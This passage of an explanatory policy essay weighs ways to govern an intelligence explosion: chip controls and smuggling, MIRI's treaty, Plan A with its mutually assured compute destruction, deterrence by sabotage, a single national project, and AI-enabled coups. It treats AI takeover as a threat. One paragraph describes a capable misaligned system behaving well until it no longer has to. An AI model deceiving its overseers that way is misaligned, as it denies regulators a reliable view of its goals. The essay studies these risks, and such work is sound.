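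One reader asked why a covert project would take more than ten years to do what the leading companies had been about a year from achieving, especially since Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. The author replied that the plan deliberately gets most of its progress from more compute and limits new algorithms, because a covert project can copy published algorithms but not chips.

That reply depends on regulators being able to hold back algorithms, which is harder to verify than a count of chips. It also depends on when the agreement begins. Another of the plan's authors considers covert projects much more worrying if governments act after an intelligence explosion is well under way, because those projects would start with far better AI systems. The authors disagreed among themselves about covert projects and say they remain very uncertain.

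### What current chip controls show

The United States already tries to control who gets advanced chips, though without China's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Court documents and investigative reporting provide evidence of nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is higher because much smuggling goes unnoticed. It is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute.

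That is more than the 500,000 in Plan A's covert project. If China had about 10% of the world's compute, the smuggled chips were about 3% of the world total, twice the share that Alexander says Plan A would miss. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because a smuggled chip may now be in an ordinary commercial data centre that China would declare under an agreement. But suppliers' records are least likely to trace these chips. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate is more than five times the low end, so nobody could be sure how many chips there were to find.

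Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials have investigated it over possible smuggling.

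Tighter US rules on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for these chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A week earlier, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity because they expected new restrictions. Negotiations for a much larger agreement would probably last longer and give everyone more time to stock up.

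It is too early to know how well the rule works, but companies seem to take the threat seriously. The later Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected to wait a year or more between major releases, twice its present interval, if it lost all access to foreign data centres. On this evidence, restricting compute can slow a leading developer considerably but would not stop one.

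*3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia's chips were probably being smuggled. Grunewald notes that Huang had spent years saying there was no evidence of this. Huang also testified that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. The testimony shows that a manufacturer can comply with the law and still not know where its products end up, though it does not help to measure smuggling. Plan A's investigators would need to check suppliers' records against inspections and other evidence.

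American control over the supply of new chips may also weaken. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a network of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be made in China. The target date is 2028, though limited domestic chip production could cause delays. If the plan succeeded, the United States could no longer restrict most of China's new compute by itself. A joint system could still cover the chips, but only if China let inspectors into its factories.

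### When the same capability needs fewer chips

Even a perfect count of chips becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with each one. Suppose developing a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today, and the compute required falls by two-thirds every year. It would take about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two and 400 after five. Inspectors looking for groups of several thousand chips would not notice a 400-chip project.

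Threefold is a round number, and recent estimates vary widely. The table shows the same job under several of them, including Tadepalli's pooled estimate and the faster rate that Chan and colleagues assumed.

| Basis for the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after five years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 65,000 | 53 years |
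| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5-fold | 1,000 | 5 years |
| Round figure | 3-fold | 400 | 4.2 years |
| Chan and colleagues' assumption | 6.3-fold | 10 | 2.5 years |

The job would also use much less electricity. At Colossus's rate of consumption, 100,000 chips draw about 150 megawatts. After five years of efficiency gains at Tadepalli's rate, and if chips kept becoming 34% more energy-efficient each year, the same job would draw about a third of a megawatt, roughly as much as 300 households.

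The first row of the table comes from the study by Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that depend on scale. The other improvements raised efficiency by only 9% a year. If this pattern continues, a group with a thousand chips will gain little from most new algorithms, because those algorithms work best on very large systems. Hardware oversight would therefore remain effective against small developers for decades.

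It would be less reassuring about a government's covert project. Such a project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, would have more compute than Colossus had in 2025, enough to benefit from many improvements that depend on scale.

The past may also be a poor guide if researchers invent a fundamentally different kind of AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a new approach to come from people working with very small models, after which tens of thousands of groups might be able to build superintelligence. One reader raised this objection with the AI Futures Project and argued that governments should restrict the publication of AI research as well as the use of large data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, was open to stricter measures if they had enough political support, but warned that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the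 risks.

An intelligence explosion would shorten all the times in the table. If efficiency improved ten times as fast as it does today, five years of gains would take six months. At Tadepalli's rate, a rule written for groups of 100,000 chips would then have to cover groups of 1,000 before a company finished its second three-month training run. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would soon have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses. That would be more intrusive and leave less room for measurement error.

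Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't indefinitely keep everyone from reaching a given capability. They suggest using it to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. *Introducing Plan A* similarly concludes that once people can train a dangerous system on the hardware of a university laboratory, countries that distrust each other will have no way to check compliance with an agreement. Alexander therefore wants them to achieve the agreement's aims within a few decades.

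Governments could extend that period by slowing the growth of compute or the improvement of algorithms. Plan A mainly restricts algorithms while the supply of chips keeps growing. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, objects that this would pile up "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn those chips to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. One contributor to the discussion of Plan A would instead restrict chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. Chip production is easier to inspect than research, so this limit would probably be easier to enforce. But it would also make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.05% of the world's compute if the total were 200 million, but 1% if governments had held the total to 10 million.

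## International agreements to slow or halt the explosion

Proposed international agreements differ on whether AI progress should stop or slow down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let AI systems keep improving up to a limit that governments raise over time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an arrangement without a treaty, in which states hold back because they fear sabotage.

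### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

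The main rules would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is well below what today's frontier models use. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

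The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their specified speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small group could therefore secretly do some training that requires approval, but training that the treaty prohibits would take years.

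Limits on training would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms need less compute. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single invention can also bring a large gain at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

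The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. The small number of experts is less reassuring now that AI systems do some of the research themselves.

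Members would pressure states that stayed outside the treaty, starting with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If members found a state or group building superintelligence anyway, they could impose sanctions and eventually act directly to disrupt the project. The treaty therefore also relies on the threat of sabotage, but only as a last resort and against a violation its members have defined in advance.

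The United States would give up its lead in AI, and in return each member would get assurance that nobody else was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. The six-month estimate may now be too long, since the Chinese company Moonshot is only about three months behind.

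The draft also assumes the halt begins before AI systems can automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues write that if it begins later, governments would have to control how companies run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive checks. AI systems already do about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed today might need those additional controls from the start.

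### Plan A and its rising ceiling

Plan A sets a capability ceiling, an agreed upper limit on how capable AI systems may be, and raises it in stages. In 2029, under the timetable in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the United States and China declare their large holdings of chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Companies can still run existing models. Most other countries join within the year, forming a body called the Consortium.

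Training resumes in 2030. Over the next five years the Consortium raises the limit on AI capabilities to the level of the best human experts in every field, then pauses again. Researchers spend the second pause on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In 2040 regulators begin to allow progress toward superintelligence.

Under a plan co-authored by Daniel Kokotajlo, most of the progress would come from extra compute, which governments could switch off if something went wrong. Companies would publish their AI research but keep their customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this openness would let the public see exactly what values companies are training into their systems.

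The terms would improve China's position. It would get access to the leading American methods and, according to Hamamoto, 20% of the world's compute and robots, about twice its share of compute in recent years. The United States would get 35% and everyone else 45%. The American government would give up much of its advantage in exchange for a lower risk of losing control of its own AI systems.

That risk would still be considerable. Eli Lifland, another co-author, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% if companies race at nearly full speed. He has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than racing. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

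### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could do this with anything from covert cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this response, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and think this arrangement already exists among the leading AI powers.

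This approach is very attractive because states don't have to sign anything. Each state can keep its own AI programme without having to trust its rivals, and gives up only an open attempt at dominance. But each must be able to tell when a rival has gone too far and respond quickly.

That would be difficult in a software intelligence explosion. In the earlier calculation, the pace rises from double today's to ten times today's in eight months. In that time a foreign government would have to notice the change inside a private company, decide that it was dangerous and carry out an attack. The company's own government might not have noticed yet. If the foreign government waited for clearer evidence, it might act too late, and if it attacked on weak evidence, it could start a war over a harmless project.

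An attack would also leave part of the danger in place, because it could destroy chips but not the algorithms that researchers remember or the models that the company had copied elsewhere. Deterrence is aimed at a state that pulls ahead. If American and Chinese companies went through an explosion at about the same speed, neither government would have an obvious reason to attack the other, even though both could lose control of their systems.

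The AI Futures Project considered one-sided sabotage as its Plan B, in which the United States attacks China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety. Lifland gives this plan a 50% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. In the project's scenario, the conflict grows from cyberattacks into physical sabotage, and the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and risking a larger war.

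### Which designs prevent an explosion

| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each party must do | Stop large training runs, ban research toward superintelligence and admit inspectors | Publish AI research, stay below the capability ceiling and admit inspectors | Avoid an open bid for dominance and be ready to sabotage one |
| What it gains | Assurance that nobody is building superintelligence, and continued use of existing AI | Supervised progress and access to leading methods | Protection from a dominant rival without giving up its own programme |
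| How the arrangement ends | Members lift the limits once they agree that superintelligence would be safe | Regulators lift the ceiling, which happens in 2040 in the scenario | No planned end |
| Effect on an explosion | Prevents it | Prevents a sudden one and paces the progress that replaces it | May prevent one state from starting alone, but sets no limit if rivals advance together |

Of the three proposals, only MIRI's treaty is designed to stop the feedback loop altogether. Plan A interrupts it twice, but between the pauses AI systems advance from roughly the point where they can automate AI research to the level of top experts in every field. Deterrence would prevent an explosion only if every state feared sabotage enough to stay well below the point where one could begin, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose it mainly as protection against one state dominating the others.

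These effects last only as long as the agreement does. A halt that collapses after eight years has delayed an explosion, and the world may by then be better or worse prepared for it than when the halt began.

### How long an agreement could last

Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3–15% chance of beginning. Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more possibilities. According to Hamamoto, the five authors who gave odds all consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely outcome, with a 25–50% chance.

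If the agreement began, it would have a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, by the paper's estimate. That is equivalent to a constant risk of slightly over 6% a year, which the table applies to agreements of different lengths.

| Length of the agreement | Chance that it survives intact |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 72% |
| 6 years, from 2029 to Plan A's second pause | 68% |
| 10 years | 52% |
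| 20 years | 27% |
| 30 years | 14% |

The risk to a real agreement would change over time, perhaps falling as officials got used to the agreement or rising as the leaders who signed it left office. The figures still show why the authors don't want to wait for decades. Hamamoto reports that they are sympathetic to a complete shutdown and think it might even be better than Plan A, but expect it to collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have only today's systems to study during the halt, so the race might resume with less safety work done than under Plan A.

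Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt, because alignment is difficult and nobody knows how long a solution will take. Leaders could shorten the halt if things went well. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could one day have to choose between letting a covert project build superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

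Arms control agreements have a mixed record. Scott Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. But Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI agreement might be harder to keep than any of these, because countries would have more to gain by leaving as the technology improved.

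Kokotajlo thinks the better comparison is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly while still spying on each other. Under Plan A, hundreds of American and Chinese officials would be in regular contact, rather than just signing a treaty, so they could adjust the rules as problems came up. But the wartime alliance had a common enemy and ended soon after that enemy was defeated. American and Chinese leaders would have to keep seeing AI as a common danger for at least ten years, including long periods when nothing had gone wrong.

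### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is that if an agreement collapsed, the chips built up in the meantime would speed up the race that followed. Under Plan A, the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson combines the growth and speed figures, and the table uses the same method to add 2035.

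| Start of the year in which the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion compared with 2030 | Time for an explosion that would have lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 25× | 15 days |
| 2035 | 1,000× | 125× | 3 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 625× | 14 hours |

The last rows are hard to believe, because Ord's minimum length for each cycle of improvement and Trammell's limit on parallel work would both slow such an explosion. But the objection holds even if compute speeds up the explosion much less. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, a collapse in 2040 would still shorten a year-long explosion to about three weeks.

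Algorithms would also accumulate, because under Plan A researchers can keep inventing new methods, which they must publish, while the Consortium decides which are too dangerous for companies to use. If a country left the agreement, it could begin using all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start an explosion by then.

MIRI's treaty has a milder form of the same weakness. It bans much of the research, so fewer dangerous methods would be available, but it lets companies keep their chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a state might then be able to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them so that people could keep using existing AI.

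### Mutually assured compute destruction

If the deal breaks down, Plan A calls for the destruction of all data centres built since it was made, which would return everyone to roughly the amount of compute they had at the beginning. Kokotajlo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that a race after a collapse could otherwise run with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

To make this possible, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of America's. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's data centres, or destroy its own to stop the other from capturing them. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Plan A calls this mutually assured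 compute destruction. Mowshowitz describes it as a version of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Under Plan A, however, both sides agree in advance where the targets are and what would justify an attack.

Davidson doubts that countries could enforce such an agreement by attacking a violator's data centres. The other side might have only days to discover a violation, since the explosion could be over within weeks. Before an attack, the violator could prepare defences for its data centres and copy its models elsewhere. If the agreement had a third powerful member, such as Europe, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy any European data centres within China's reach.

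Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence discourages a first strike because the victim would strike back. To enforce a deal by destroying compute, a government would have to strike first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres too. To stop the violator from soon rebuilding, the strikes would also have to destroy the new factories and robots, which would make up most of the economy by the mid-2030s.

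China would also have a strategic reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States. Each country could keep older chips in protected storage, but China's reserve would be about a tenth of America's, so punishing an American violation would leave China further behind than doing nothing. To punish it anyway, China's leaders would have to fear an uncontrolled explosion more than American superiority.

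AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would solve the problem of hesitation, but it would leave a decision close to an act of war to the technology that the agreement is supposed to control. Davidson leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly instead, but is still sympathetic to Plan A overall and unsure which approach is safer.

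Plan A's reply therefore works in theory, provided both governments hold firm under pressure. But it covers only compute. The published algorithms would survive the destruction of every data centre, so even a complete reset of compute would leave the world closer to an intelligence explosion than it was in 2029.

### Other objections to Plan A

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of Plan A, calls it an optimistic forecast. In Mowshowitz's summary of the criticism, readers can't easily tell which events in the scenario are goals and which were included for realism. Ngo also expects disruptions other than a race between the United States and China, and would prefer a slower transfer of power to AI systems. Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author, replied that one of its supplements separates the hopes from the predictions.

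Ngo also expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than the scenario does. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute similarly argues that even 50% growth over five years would be extraordinary in a rich country like the United States, and Plan A has it happening in one. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth would leave the recommendations largely unchanged. But Plan A relies partly on sharing profits with the public to maintain support for the agreement. Every American adult would receive $45,000 in 2032, paid for by fees on compute and robots. If the growth didn't come, governments would have less to offer voters in return for the restrictions, and the agreement would be more likely to fail.

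Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, considers Plan A the best concrete picture of a good future so far but doubts that it would work as written. He thinks people using AI systems to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and would be unlikely to honestly conclude that they should stop. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development completely.

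The economist Maxwell Tabarrok, who would rather not slow down at all, asks what researchers could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if they had paused in 2023, years before it existed. This is a good argument against stopping very early, but it applies less well to Plan A. Larsen points out that the plan is to scale quickly to systems as capable as the best human experts and pause there, so researchers would have those systems to study.

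Ramez Naam, a technology writer, believes that the plan's limits on compute and research violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, but he would reconsider given evidence of a fast takeoff and a real danger of losing control. Kyle Corbitt finds the scenario's technology plausible but calls its politics naive. Canadian voters would have to accept thousands of Chinese data centres, placed in Canada because the United States could easily attack them there.

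### Conditions for lifting the limits

Most of these disputes are about when it would be safe to continue. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending MIRI's halt. Alignment researchers would need years of success in solving real problems, and experts would have to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A single, globally monitored project should also be in place to carry the work forward cautiously. World leaders could add further conditions, such as a way to deal with mass unemployment or to prevent a small group from gaining too much power.

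Each added condition makes a premature restart less likely but lengthens the halt, which gives the treaty more time to collapse. Scher and colleagues leave members to decide how many years of success are enough, whose agreement counts as a consensus, and whether one country could veto the restart.

Under Plan A, regulators must have high confidence that a system is safe before they raise the ceiling. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the second pause can continue indefinitely. Once regulators raise the ceiling, they can't easily lower it again, because in the scenario governments gradually hand over so many institutions and machines to AI systems that people can no longer shut everything down.

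A good safety record would be a weak reason to take that step. Kokotajlo warns that a very capable system with the wrong goals might realise this and behave well until it no longer had to. Regulators would then see the same results from a dangerous system as from a safe one. They would need a way to examine a system's goals directly, or an account of its training that rules out such deception.

The two designs also differ on who would do the research. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could plausibly finish in a few years. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI researchers an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and the ones most able to solve the problem would also be the most dangerous. Plan A's second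 pause may be long enough if AI systems can safely help, but otherwise people might need the decades that MIRI asks for, and few agreements last that long.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have not agreed to any limits on its development. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials thought Washington could benefit by learning about China's progress and weaknesses.

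US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Analysts had low expectations of the presidents' meeting later that week, and Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw little hope of a deal.

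At that meeting in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI as a whole. The Chinese State Council's statement calls the forum the "AI Dialogue".

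*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Trump-Xi summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is closer to the aims of MIRI and the AI Futures Project, but China can easily call for this without accepting inspectors.

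In November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not defined it. The new US rules on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the summit.

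A channel for reporting incidents would be useful under any of the three designs, but most of all under deterrence by sabotage, where a government might mistake an accident for an attack. To begin, MIRI's treaty and Plan A would also require each country to declare its chips and let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. Hamamoto reports that the group changed its advice in August 2026, writing that it might be better for the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. Moonshot's success after Anthropic tightened its defences against copying suggests that the dependence is only partial. An American limit might therefore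 let China catch up, but Congress could pass one without waiting for China to agree.

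## Putting development in a single project

A government could go beyond regulating AI companies by merging them into one project and forbidding anyone else to work at the frontier. This would be the strongest form of central management. Most such proposals concern an American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking.

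The idea has had official support in Washington. In 2024, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, criticises a milder proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a 50% public stake in the major companies, worth about $7 trillion. A public stake would not by itself create a single project, because companies with the same part-owner can still compete.

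The US government has also gained a lot of control without owning anything. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic disabled two models for all customers after the government put export controls on them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month later the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the administration approves private companies' releases. These powers affect who can use a finished model but leave several companies free to develop the next one.

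### From a project to a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency has effective control over its domain and can permanently prevent threats to its supremacy, from inside or outside. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, a dominant AI system, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. He thinks a good singleton could solve problems that defeat separate states, such as arms races, and could strictly limit its own power, but a bad one would be especially terrible because nobody could ever remove it.

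An American project would at first control AI in only one country. To become a singleton, it would need a large lead over foreign rivals, which an intelligence explosion could provide. It would then have to turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to overcome all opposition), perhaps by disabling other countries' weapons or data centres. Finally, it would have to stop everyone else from building comparable AI. The process could fail at any of these points. The explosion might slow down and let rivals catch up, a country with nuclear weapons might refuse to give in, or the project's leaders might decide not to try.

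Some people think AI development will end up in one place whatever governments do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disagrees. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can still pay for itself. Governments can also be heavily involved through contracts and partnerships. A company might gain a decisive advantage by automating its research first, but Forethought thinks regulators could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

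According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, so this rule would keep buyers within about a year of the leader at today's pace, or about five weeks if progress were ten times as fast. Without the rule, they could fall much further behind.

### How large an American project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much compute a national project could gather. It assumes the government would pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today. Three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

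Berg and Ho checked this against Nvidia's sales. If the project got most of the AI chips that American companies owned or were set to buy, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Their overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They thought the government could secure this power, since power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and officials could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

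Berg and Ho assumed that money and political support would be available. They warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and that very large training runs require time for smaller trial runs first. Nobody has started such a project, so the 2027 date now depends on whether companies have themselves bought enough chips for the government to pool.

Even without extra spending, pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring its compute growth forward by about a year. Plan A estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. At that rate, pooling alone would make an explosion about three times faster, so one that would have lasted a year would take about four months. A merger meant to buy time for safety work would therefore leave less time for it unless the project deliberately slowed down.

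### What a merger could gain

An AI developer could hold back more easily if it had no domestic rivals. Three American companies are now so evenly matched that any of them would fall behind if it paused. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project could choose one set of danger thresholds and stop when it reached them, without worrying that another American company would keep going.

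A single American project would still face competition from China. Moonshot is about three months behind, so if the project paused at today's frontier, it would lose its lead in roughly that time. Pooling compute could produce a larger lead, which would allow a longer pause. Forethought notes that, paradoxically, speeding up American development could reduce racing later. But this would work only if China didn't speed up too, and if the American politicians who had created the project to beat China were willing to let it pause.

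A merger would also leave fewer opportunities for someone to build a dangerous system. If three independent projects each had a 10% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27%. The difference in risk between three projects and one is smaller in practice, because companies use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes. A single project's risk could also be above 10% if nobody outside it had the knowledge to criticise its work.

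Security is another reason to merge. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent a determined state from stealing their models. A treaty would also be easier to verify, because inspectors would have only one developer to deal with.

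### What it could cost

A single project would be a bigger target, and foreign governments might attack it sooner and harder. Forethought adds that a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. If thieves got in, they might take everything at once. The government could instead set high security standards for separate companies, or protect them itself. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work.

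China might respond by merging its own developers, possibly more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the project too. The American merger might then intensify the international race without giving the United States a longer lead.

Competition also has some safety benefits, which a merger would remove. Companies examine one another's systems, and they publish safety research partly to look responsible. If one company chooses a bad approach, another may show that a different one works. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes preserving some of this variety by giving each line of safety research its own team. That would help, but the project's leaders could close a team that embarrassed them, which they couldn't do to a competing company.

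Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad. Its best guess is that a single project would be bad overall, because it would put too much power in too few hands. Forethought would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation could not control racing between companies.

This judgement depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Forethought's writers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Lifland's figures for Plan A imply a 75% chance of takeover if companies race at nearly full speed. Someone who accepted the higher figure might reasonably tolerate a much greater concentration of power if a single project would reduce the risk of takeover.

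An international project might avoid provoking China by including it. Forethought explored this in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue. Members who distrusted one another would have a reason to watch the project closely. But if they succeeded in banning all other frontier development, the project would have no outside competitor and would already be close to a singleton.

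### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out new policies, and engineers to keep the electricity on. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup by hardline officials collapsed within days. *AI-enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the protection that this dependence on other people provides, even in an established democracy.

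The process could begin with ordinary attempts to save time and money. A single project would first replace most of its own researchers with AI systems. Government departments and the armed forces would then adopt those systems for planning and administration, and eventually for weapons that need no crew. Nobody would need to be planning a coup at this stage. But each time an AI system takes over a job, there is one fewer person who might refuse or report an illegal order.

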